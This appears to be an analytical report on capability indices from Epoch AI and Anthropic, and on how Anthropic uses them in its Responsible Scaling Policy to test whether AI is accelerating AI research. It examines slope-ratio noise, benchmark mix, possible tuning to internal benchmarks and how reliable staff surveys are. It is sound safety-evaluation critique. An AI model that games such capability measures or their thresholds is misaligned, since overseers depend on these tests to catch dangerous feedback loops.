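Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, using only the earlier data, and compared how well the curves predicted the following six months. The measures were the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics scale, and a scale based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. WeirdML V2 showed none, but it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

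For the three measures that accelerated, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so it remains unclear whether progress sped up once and then held steady, as the two lines imply, or keeps getting faster, as an exponential curve implies. The difference matters a great deal for fears about self-improving AI. Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

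It also warns that the acceleration may not be general. The three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately tried to improve. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, because computers can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, which probably include giving someone useful practical help in a biology laboratory. The index's acceleration is therefore weak evidence that biological risk is growing faster.

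METR's time horizon also accelerated in 2024, but this is not fully independent confirmation, because it too is based on software tasks and many of the same models appear in both series. The two analyses of METR's data also differ on the size of the change. Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, a 75% increase in speed, while Epoch AI found a 40% increase. METR's results were not among the paper's 38 benchmarks, but Epoch AI now includes them in the index, so any future agreement between the two measures will be partly due to this overlap.

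One of Epoch's rules may also favour newer models. When a model has been tested at several levels of thinking effort, the index uses its highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what it can do. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high. If four settings are equally good and each score has a random error of 2 percentage points, the best of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. Older models that ran at only one setting don't get this advantage. Nobody has reported how much this adds to the trend, but it is unlikely to account for most of a near doubling in pace.

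### When revised values change the conclusion

Epoch AI notes that new results can change a model's index value even if nobody has retested that model, because it fits all the data jointly. The table compares the edition that uses data to December 2025 with a later Epoch AI edition, which includes models released up to at least June 2026.

| Model | Earlier edition | Later edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
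| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.80 | 126.19 | +0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 126.57 | 126.51 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.33 | 128.80 | +0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.28 | 142.67 | +0.39 |

This re-estimation is harmless for most purposes. The order of the five models stays the same, and each new value lies well inside the model's earlier interval. In both editions, o1 is far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

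Comparisons between models with close scores are less reliable. The later edition puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8). If the next edition raised the first score by 0.4 and lowered the second by 0.4, the two models would tie. The scores for GPT-4 and o1 have already changed by that much between editions.

Slope ratios are even more sensitive because they depend on differences between values. The gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 4.20 points in the earlier edition and 3.81 in the later one, while the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 rose from 12.28 to 12.67. These revisions of less than half a point increased the ratio of the second gain to the first by 14%, from 2.9 to 3.3. A line fitted through many models would change less. But Ho and colleagues' ratio of 1.95 was so close to their threshold of 2 that lowering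 the early slope from 0.352 to 0.344 would have been enough to cross it. A conclusion that depends on the edition used is too unreliable to trigger a safety measure.

Changing an anchor has a different effect, because it can stretch or compress the scale. In a reply under the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the model set to 150 is GPT-5 at medium thinking effort, but in the December 2025 table it is GPT-5 at high effort. Suppose the high-effort version was one point better on the original scale. Setting it to 150 would compress 21 old points into 20, so a model at 161.7 would fall to 160.2, and a rate of 15 points a year would become 14.3. Slope ratios would stay the same, but a safety rule that allowed a fixed number of points a year would unintentionally become slightly looser. Such details matter because Anthropic has built a safety threshold on its own version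 of the index.

Revisions are most likely to mislead when they stretch one part of the scale more than another. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. When stronger models arrive and those estimates fall, the values of the latest models could fall too, which would reduce the recent slope.

The spacing of the scale also depends on the shape of the curve. On the S-shaped curve, going from 80% to 95% on a benchmark takes two and a half times as much added ability as going from 50% to 65%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which both gains take the same amount. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump on the index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes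 that general capability has such consistent intervals. The two curves fit the scores equally well, so the fit does not settle the disagreement.

An audit of a similar scale shows how much can depend on the spacing between models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted an ability scale to 782 models and 64 benchmarks, mostly with data from Epoch, to measure how fast AI prices were falling for a given level of quality. Ten benchmarks linked the older models to the newer ones. Six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, which could be due to contamination or to other differences between the years. When Zhu refitted the scale without those six, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998). But the estimated fall in prices slowed from 0.89 to 0.38 log units a year when Zhu treated the ability estimates as exact. In Zhu's preplanned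 analysis, which allows for error in those estimates, it slowed from 0.51 to 0.34, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, the average ability of the models on sale rose by nearly the same amount with the six benchmarks (1.48 standard deviations) as without them (1.55). The relation between ability and price did change. So the audit shows that a result that depends on spacing can change a lot even when the ranking hardly does, but it did not find that progress itself was slower than it had seemed. In their own check, Ho and colleagues fitted their scale 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks and got average rates of mostly 0.43 to 0.64 units a year. This supports the average speed, but they don't report how much the slope ratio varied across those fits.

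### One ability or several

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they chose it for simplicity, so the useful question is how much it distorts the results.

A single number predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit accounts for 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25 it accounts for 71%. Burnham, the benchmark analyst quoted earlier, searched nearly the same data for the combinations of scores that best separate the models. The most important combination was close to the general ability that the index measures. He called the second "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models.

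As with the translation into time horizons, some of this agreement arises because newer models do better on nearly everything. The agreement was weaker when Zhu used question-level results from five benchmarks, estimated ability separately from each, and compared the rankings with the general scale. The median correlation was 0.73, but for a set of chess puzzles it was only 0.10. The data were too sparse to test properly whether ability has one dimension or several, and Zhu classes the assumption that it has one as "not established".

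Models from different companies also have different strengths relative to the index. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's coding advantage has persisted through most generations, while its gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Gemini models score higher on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, than the index predicts. Two models with the same index value can therefore differ considerably in a skill that matters for safety.

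The greater danger for a trend is that the mix of skills behind the number changes. Many of the older benchmarks in the index test common sense and general knowledge. Strong models have saturated these tests, so they can no longer measure much recent progress. Many of the newer ones test programming, mathematics or work with computer tools, which companies train hard for. Suppose coding ability rises by 2 points every year and everything else by 1 point. If coding makes up 30% of the useful evidence at first and 70% later, the combined score's growth goes from 1.3 to 1.7 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.3, although no ability has accelerated.

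The real index's weights are less explicit than those in this example, but they still depend on arbitrary choices. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions. The index has also grown from the paper's 38 benchmarks to 59. The additions include both more coding tests and tests of paid professional work, so the mix has not shifted in only one direction.

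Ho and colleagues looked for signs that companies had tuned their models to particular benchmarks. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one leading company had published results with ten on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to roughly two to three months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. This offers some reassurance against crude tuning to well-known tests, but it does not rule out the shift in the example above, because a company that trains its models on programming in general will raise their scores on both well-known and obscure coding benchmarks.

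Epoch publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software, and one for cybersecurity that adds tests the general index leaves out. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate only the models' abilities, which puts every version on the same level as the general index. If all companies' models improved faster at coding than at anything else, the general fit would largely account for the difference by giving coding benchmarks steeper slopes. The software version can show that Claude is better at coding than its rivals, but not whether coding as a whole has advanced faster than other skills. Measuring that requires a unit from outside the fit, such as hours of human work.

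## Anthropic's acceleration test: a capability index used for a safety threshold

Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch index to help judge whether AI has begun to speed up AI research to a dangerous degree. This judgement is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic would consider the policy's threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if the pace of AI progress accelerated dramatically, for example by doubling, for reasons related to the automation of AI research. Anthropic describes such a doubling as compressing two years of progress into one.

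The danger is a feedback loop in which each generation of models speeds up the development of the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model on 7 April, explains that the company wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before progress becomes extreme. The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, because one based on the overall pace of progress would also trigger if extra staff or computing power sped up the work.

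Mythos Preview was much more capable than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's older evidence about automated research came from a set of research tasks. A model that failed them probably lacked the abilities needed to speed up research much. But Mythos Preview beat the best human results on these tasks, as had the models just before it, so Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to show that a model fell short of the threshold. In the same document, Anthropic introduced a capability trend as further evidence.

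### Ruling out acceleration with a trend

Anthropic argues that if the trend shows no acceleration in general capabilities, one can be reasonably sure that AI has not accelerated them. If the trend does show acceleration, someone must investigate whether AI was the cause. This approach is attractive because nobody needs to know how AI helps researchers, or how much, as long as the trend stays straight.

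The argument assumes that, without AI's help, progress would have continued at its old speed. Suppose the index used to rise by 16 points a year. Computing power then becomes scarcer and good ideas harder to find, so human researchers alone would now manage only 8 points a year, but AI doubles their pace to 16. The slope ratio is 16/16, or 1, and the trend is straight, even though AI has doubled the pace of progress, which is what the threshold describes. The ratio doesn't detect the doubling because it compares the current pace with the past pace, not with the pace researchers would now manage without AI. Anthropic itself expects returns to research effort to diminish over time, so the assumption may well be false.

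AI help in the baseline period causes a similar error. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.25 then and speeds it up by a factor of 2 now, the slope ratio is 2/1.25, or 1.6. An analyst looking for a ratio of 2 would miss the twofold speedup.

The index also registers some kinds of progress late or not at all. A model that speeds up research affects the index only after the models it helped to build have been trained and tested. Research that makes an equally good model five times cheaper does not raise the index, because the index records only the highest scores. The index needs questions hard enough to separate the best models, and Anthropic says such questions are in short supply.

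The index could therefore stay on trend even if AI were accelerating progress. A straight trend over a year or more would still be good evidence against an extreme acceleration, because a slowdown elsewhere would have to cancel it almost exactly. It is much weaker evidence against a recent doubling, which is when Anthropic wants its threshold to trigger.

### How Anthropic builds its index

Anthropic copied Epoch's code and fits the same kind of item response model to a larger collection of benchmarks. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own internal ones. Anthropic fits all the data together so that its own models and other companies' models share one scale of difficulty. It calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI.

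A small number of shared benchmarks and models link the private and public data, so link error could be large. Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Outsiders can repeat the method on public scores but cannot reproduce Anthropic's numbers.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots only its own models. It scores different configurations of a model separately, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, and keeps the highest score. It then drops every model that did not set a new record. This leaves few points (eight before Mythos Preview, according to one later description of the trend). Anthropic fits two straight lines to them, one on each side of a chosen breakpoint, and calculates the ratio of their slopes. It repeats this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest one. Anthropic argues that so few points are enough because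 its earlier trend was steady.

Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the slope ratio held up. And it refitted the whole scale at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This second check matters because Ho and colleagues' version of the method raised false alarms in more than a third of their simulated histories. Anthropic gives no figures for either check, and its descriptions of the outcome are hard to reconcile. It writes in its account of the method that the removals confirm "the relative stability of the slope ratio", but in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and the method. Perhaps the direction of the bend was stable but its size was not, which would fit both statements.

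Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look more or less exceptional. It uses the benchmarks its staff already track, which it acknowledges is also a selection.

The published error bars reflect only part of this uncertainty. Anthropic refits the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. But these draws overlap heavily, so their results vary too little. If a score were a simple average over 40 benchmarks, the spread between random draws of 32 would be only half the error that comes from having those 40 benchmarks and not another 40 of the same kind. Statisticians correct for this by doubling the spread. Anthropic mentions no such correction, so its intervals may be about half as wide as they should be. Even a corrected interval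 would not account for the bias if the whole collection over-represents skills that Anthropic's researchers were trying to improve.

### A slope measured over 61 days

Anthropic reports slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three breakpoints splits the series. This range is not a confidence interval, and each ratio has its own uncertainty as well. Because the range includes 2, whether Anthropic's rate of progress at least doubled also depends on the breakpoint.

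*Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the slopes behind the ratios, taken from Anthropic's chart. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The early slope hardly changes, and nearly all the difference between the ratios comes from the length of the later period, which is over four months with the first breakpoint and 61 days with the second.

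A slope of 67.4 points a year implies a gain of 11.3 points in 61 days, but the post's author reads scores of roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off the same chart, a gain of only 8. A passage from the Opus 4.7 system card, quoted by a reader under the post, supports the smaller figure. In it, Anthropic puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend line, which rose by 13.6 points a year, or 2.3 points in those 61 days. If Opus 4.6 lay on that line, Mythos Preview scored 8.1 points higher than Opus 4.6, a rate of about 48 points a year. The 11.3-point and 8-point gains would be consistent if the chart dated Mythos Preview to about 21 March, or if the fitted line at the breakpoint passed about three points below Opus 4.6's actual score. Either way, the ratio of 4.3 is based on a fitted line, and the gain between the two models' own scores gives a ratio nearer 3.

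Small errors in the gain cause large errors in the slope because 61 days is only a sixth of a year. An error of one point in the gain becomes an error of six points a year in the slope. An error of 4 points becomes about 24 points a year, which is more than the early slope of 16 assumed in the table.

| Gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Late slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
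| 4 points | 24 | 1.5 |
| 5.3 points | 32 | 2.0 |
| 8 points | 48 | 3.0 |
| 12 points | 72 | 4.5 |

Errors of 4 points are realistic. Anthropic calls the error bars on Mythos Preview quite large, and the interval it later published for that model's successor extends about 4 points in each direction. An error of that size could produce anything from modest acceleration to more than a fourfold increase.

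The same arithmetic shows that the test would be slow to detect the acceleration it is meant to catch. If progress doubled from 16 to 32 points a year, the index would be only 2.7 points above its old trend after 61 days and 4 points above it after three months. If the scores at both ends of the period have independent errors of 4 points, the combined error is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, and the index would take more than four months to rise that far above the trend. The wait would be shorter if the errors are partly correlated, as they probably are for two Claude models tested on many of the same benchmarks, and longer if the published intervals were doubled.

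The trend also depends on which dates are used. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. A gain of eight points in 19 days would be a rate of over 150 points a year. That comparison is unfair, because staff had also used Opus 4.6 before its release, and the February version of Mythos Preview was not the final one. But a company flattens its own trend if it holds its best model back for longer than usual and steepens it if it hurries a release, so a safety measure based on release dates needs a rule for changes in release timing.

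### Whether AI caused the bend

Having found a bend, Anthropic had to explain why it did not count as crossing the threshold. It gives four reasons.

The most direct evidence is that the gains Anthropic could identify came from human research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. It says this is the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the details of the research are sensitive. It gave more detail to a few external reviewers it chose, and only they can check this.

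Interviews are a reasonable way to find out who had an idea, but they are less suited to measuring how much AI sped up the work by writing the code and running the experiments. That help comes in many small pieces, and the person with the idea naturally gets the credit. Anthropic also refers only to the gains it can identify. A further problem is that Anthropic is assessing itself. Crossing the threshold would have consequences for the company, and this evidence is the hardest for others to examine.

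Anthropic's second reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI contribution came from earlier models, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview itself will do. This is correct, but it also undermines the rule-out argument, because a straight line up to Mythos Preview could not have shown that the model doesn't speed up research. On this reasoning, the index can be used to clear a model only after its successors exist, and by then staff have been using it for months.

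The third reason is that, according to Anthropic, overall progress rises much less than staff productivity, because researchers still need scarce computing power to test their ideas at scale. In an internal survey, technical staff estimated how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity compared with having no AI, and the geometric mean of their estimates was about fourfold. Anthropic estimates that a gain of this size yields less than a doubling of progress, and that a doubling would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

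Outsiders can check part of this, and they disagree with Anthropic's numbers. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, which is close to Anthropic's threshold. One way to compare the two positions is to assume that progress grows as productivity raised to a fixed power. The table shows the power implied by each side's figures.

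| | Anthropic | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Implied power | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Progress if staff are 1.6 times as productive | 1.09 times | 1.21 times |
| Progress if staff are 4 times as productive | 1.30 times | 1.75 times |
| Productivity needed to double progress | about 40 times | 5.6 times |

How near the threshold is depends on which power is correct. On Anthropic's figures, a doubling is far away even if the survey is right. A doubling on Greenblatt's figures would require staff to be 5.6 times as productive, and the survey average was already 4 times.

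The survey results were probably too optimistic, however. The survey was an informal, opt-in poll with 130 staff responses, and Anthropic warned against relying on quick reactions to such a question. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that software engineers in a METR study greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. He reports that Greenblatt puts the true productivity gain at about 1.6 times, and calculates that this would multiply the pace of progress by only about 1.2.

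The same calculation supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the interviews do. In February, staff said that Opus 4.6 made them 2.5 times as productive on average. If that is accurate, and the power is 0.40, the value less favourable to Anthropic, progress would be 1.45 times as fast as with no AI. The jump to Mythos Preview implies a ratio of about 3. An early version of Mythos Preview was also in use within three weeks of Opus 4.6's release, so most of the work on it must have been done before Opus 4.6 was available. AI help could have contributed to the bend, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

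Finally, Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real but turned out to be smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Outsiders cannot check these cases. Anthropic also admits that it followed up only positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that nobody had noticed. Routine work could also add up to a large effect without any spectacular discovery.

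Todd thinks other explanations are more likely than a feedback loop. One unusual data point barely changes the best estimate of a trend. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the public index and may have caught up. It may also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger, and a company cannot repeat such an increase every two months.

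Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored only 1.0 point above the old trend. This is some evidence against a large general speedup in Anthropic's research, which should have helped both models, and for a one-off increase in size, which would lift only the larger model. It also counts slightly against Anthropic's own explanation, because a human research advance might have been expected to help Opus 4.7 too, unless it applied only to training the larger model.

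Anthropic's main reason, separate from the four above, was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and found it nowhere near able to replace them, especially the senior researchers. This was a qualitative judgement by the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. It bears most directly on the part of the threshold about replacing researchers, though Anthropic argues that a model without such broad ability is also unlikely to double the pace of progress. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The index had prompted an investigation, which is how Ho and colleagues recommend using such a method, but Anthropic based its conclusion on evidence that is mostly private.

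### The index after April

Anthropic has continued to report the index. Its system cards from May and July give these scores:

| Card | Model | Score | 95% interval | Benchmarks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | Not stated | 11 |
| May | Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | Not stated | 11 |
| May | Mythos Preview | 158.3 | Not stated | 11 |
| July | Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
| July | Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |

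Anthropic used 11 benchmarks for Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on the smaller set, compared with 161 on the April chart. Its lead over Opus 4.7 was 4.2 points, close to the 4.5 that the April figures imply, so the smaller set lowered both models' scores by a similar amount. It is therefore safe to compare scores within a report but not across reports. For example, combining the April score for Opus 4.6 with the May score for Mythos Preview would give a gain of 5.3 points instead of 8, and a slope ratio of 2 instead of 3.

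The scores would change between reports even if the benchmarks stayed the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company refits the entire scale for every report, so new values do not exactly match old ones. It describes the shifts as well within the error bars, which are about 4 points in each direction. But over two months, a 2-point shift changes the slope by 12 points a year.

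Anthropic's scale sets the original June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, as Epoch's index does. Todd had heard that Anthropic mistakenly used the improved version released later that year, which would have made its scores too high. The July card lists the original version, so Anthropic either corrected the mistake or never made it. Changing the anchor would not affect the slope ratio.

Anthropic's treatment of Opus 5 matters more. Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest score Anthropic has measured, yet Anthropic classes it as a non-frontier model and leaves it out of the slope ratio. Anthropic correctly points out that the score is statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. But the April method excludes models that fail to advance the frontier, and by its point estimate Opus 5 does advance it. If a new record counts only when it is statistically distinguishable from the previous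 one, several earlier records might not count either.

Leaving Opus 5 out does not seem to hide an acceleration. If Opus 4.6 still scores about 153 on the July scale, Opus 5 gained 9 points over it in 169 days, or about 20 points a year. That is about 1.2 times the early slope, far below the April ratios. The old trend would have reached 159 or 160 by then, so Opus 5 was only two or three points above it, compared with nearly six for Mythos Preview. These figures mix two editions of the index and could be off by several points, but they look more like a single jump than a lasting acceleration.

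They also show a weakness in using only record-setting models. When a company's models stop improving, no new scores enter the calculation, so the slope ratio doesn't reflect the slowdown until another model sets a record. Excluding weaker models makes sense for a company that sells several sizes at once, since releasing a small model doesn't mean the company's capabilities have declined. The trend could still account for time without a record by using the best score available on each date.

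Anthropic's interpretation of the July result is broadly consistent with these figures. It notes that Opus 5 is the first Opus-class model to score above the old trend, sees no further acceleration, and calls the evidence inconclusive. It now also relies on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, including estimates of productivity and of how much work AI assists with. Unlike the index, these measures can address the cause directly. They show that AI helps substantially with well-defined engineering tasks, but they do not show a lasting doubling of overall progress. Anthropic has published only some of them, for competitive reasons.

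In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, finding no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Requiring the acceleration to be sustained is sensible because a two-month slope is noisy, but the test needs a minimum period. Without one, a company can dismiss any acceleration as too recent, and waiting longer conflicts with the aim of catching a feedback loop early. The threshold in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* requires at least three months of faster progress.

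### Why Mythos Preview looks ordinary on the public index

Soon after the April announcement, outside observers argued that Mythos Preview did not break the trend. Todd cites an estimate that it scores about 161 on Epoch's public index, which would put it on the faster trend that began in 2024. He finds that on Anthropic's index it represents about six months of progress in two months. The Epoch estimate does not necessarily amount to an independent check that failed to confirm Anthropic's result.

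A reader pointed out under Todd's article that the estimate was not independent. Epoch had not yet published a score for the model, and Ramez Naam, a technology writer, had produced the estimate by converting Anthropic's own scores to the public scale. *Over eight months of progress in two* adds that Naam used a Claude model for the conversion, and that his value for Claude 3 Opus does not match the published one, although most of his other values do.

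The same data can support both readings because each uses a different baseline. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while Naam's chart compared it with the best models from any company. If the industry's best score rises by 15 points a year, a company that starts 5 points behind and catches up in two months gains 7.5 points. That is a rate of 45 points a year, three times the industry's pace, even though the industry's best score has stayed on trend. Todd remarked that Anthropic had been lagging on the public index, so catching up could plausibly explain at least part of the bend.

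Comparing a company with its own past catches more real accelerations than comparing it with the industry, and also raises more false alarms. A feedback loop could begin inside one company, and an industry average might hide it for a while. But a company can also catch up by adopting methods its rivals already use or by buying more computing power, and neither involves AI doing research. Anthropic's dataset already includes other companies' models, so Anthropic could publish both comparisons.

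The mix of benchmarks may also explain some of the contrast. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's collection contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, whereas mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's index. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely, because agentic coding matters more for automating research. The forum post, however, raises the concern that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. Nobody outside the company can test this while the benchmarks are private.

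The uncertainty about the bend carries over to forecasts based on it. The post's estimate that Mythos Preview could handle software tasks that take a person 87 hours takes the ratio of 4.28 at face value, counting two months of work as 8.6 months of progress. With the 8-point gain, or about six months of progress, the same method gives 48 hours. Todd got about 40 hours from the usual relation between Anthropic's index and METR's time horizon.

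A model can also have an ordinary score on a general index and an extraordinary one in a single dangerous skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks using a modified version of Epoch's index method. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The analysis concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill.

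## Anthropic's AI research tasks: a threshold test reused as a trend

Before it had a capability index, Anthropic relied partly on its set of research tasks, which it was already using for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A program scores the results, and experts wrote reference solutions for most of the tasks. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes six:

- Kernel optimisation: make a kernel, a small routine that does heavy arithmetic, run faster.
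- Language-model training: speed up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor (a CPU).
- Time-series forecasting: predict values in a series with as little error as possible.
- Robot control: train a four-legged robot to perform well at a movement task.
- Novel compiler: write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, for an unusual new language.
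- Text-based task: build software around a weaker Claude model so that it does better at a task set in text.

### What a failure rules out

Anthropic used its AI research tasks to rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold, which at the time was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A model with that ability should be able to speed up a small program, so a model that failed was probably below the threshold. Passing the tasks does not show that a model could do the whole job. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic describes the tasks as short pieces of work that a junior researcher might do on any day, whereas the full job also requires long projects and collaboration with other people.

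Suppose 10% of new models could do the whole job, and that 95% of those pass the tasks, as do half of the rest. A model that fails then has a 1% chance of being able to do the job, while one that passes has a 17% chance. Now suppose models get better at short tasks, and 90% of those that couldn't do the whole job now pass. A pass then raises the chance only from 10% to 10.5%. Failures also become less informative, because they lower the chance to 5% instead of 1%.

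Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks, but 11 of the 16 Anthropic staff surveyed said it was unlikely that the model could replace a junior colleague, even after three months of work on the surrounding software. The other five said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic questioned those five and found that they had been thinking of an easier standard or had become more pessimistic. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace a junior colleague. Questioning only the staff who gave positive answers biases the survey toward a negative result, but most of the original answers were already negative.

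When explaining the tasks, Anthropic also made a claim in the other direction, that models able to solve them would "meaningfully assist in the development of new models" and speed up AI research. That may well be true, but providing some assistance is a much lower bar than replacing a researcher or doubling the pace of progress.

### From threshold to trend

In November 2025, Anthropic called its AI research tasks saturated or close to it. In February 2026, it said they were no longer useful for ruling anything out and that it was discontinuing them, but it still listed all six in that month's Sonnet 4.6 card. It has since kept reporting some of them, and in July it gave the purpose as "historical and trend comparison".

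The table combines the results that Anthropic published in April with those from July.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× | 372× | 431× | 449× | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
| Training, average speed-up | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 50.7× | 69.6× | 68.5× | 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
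| Training, harder version | – | – | – | – | 8.4× | 14.2× | 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Robot control, best score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 24.7 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 12 = 4 hours |
| Compiler, complex tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% | 70% | 85% | 81% | 90% = 40 hours |

No model has reached the compiler threshold, and Opus 5 also missed the forecasting threshold. Anthropic rightly does not conclude that each miss shows the model lacks something needed to speed up research, although a strict reading of the rule-out argument would imply this. A model could be very useful to AI researchers and still fail a fifth of the tests for an unusual programming language.

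A threshold test has to be accurate only near its threshold, but tracking a trend requires scores that are comparable across the whole range. These tasks also give very different trends. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, the training speed-up quadrupled, the kernel speed-up rose by 78%, the robot score rose by 61%, and the forecasting error hardly changed.

Anthropic's selection also favours tasks that show growth. Anthropic reports the tasks with no maximum score, plus the compiler task, and leaves out those on which recent models all score about the same. This selection suits a comparison between two new models, but the suite is a biased sample for judging how fast research ability is growing overall.

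### Speed-up factors as units

A speed-up factor is the running time of the original code divided by that of the model's version, so it depends partly on how slow the original was. If the original takes 60 minutes and the model's version takes 3, the factor is 20. If a needless delay in the original made it take 120 minutes, the same model-written version would have a factor of 40.

Comparing two models on the same code removes some of this dependence. If one model scores 20 and another 40, the second model's program runs twice as fast as the first's, however slow the original was. But making a program run twice as fast does not necessarily take twice as much work or skill.

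On the kernel task, equal gains in speed-up take very different amounts of human work. Anthropic estimates that a person needs about seven extra hours to go from 4× to 200×, or 28 points of speed-up an hour. Going from 200× to 300× takes another 32 hours, or about three points an hour. Each point in the higher range therefore takes about nine times as much work. A log scale would be uneven too, because the first step multiplies the speed by 50 and the second by only 1.5.

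Hours of human work are not a clearly better unit, because only three scores have been matched to hours, and all three matches are estimates. The 40-hour mark, at 300×, is missing from the Opus 4.5 card and appears in the Opus 4.6 card. Recent models have passed it, so their hours have to be extrapolated. If hours keep rising with the score at the same rate as between 200× and 300×, Opus 5's 449× corresponds to about 88 hours. If each equal percentage gain in score instead keeps multiplying the hours by the same factor, it corresponds to about 199. The published data give no reason to prefer either figure.

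### Changes that break the comparison

The kernel score also depends on the scaffold, Anthropic's word for part of the harness. Opus 4.6 reached 190× with the standard scaffold, just short of the 8-hour mark, and 427× with an experimental one, well past the 40-hour mark. Anthropic took this as a sign that the available tools had been limiting the result more than the model had.

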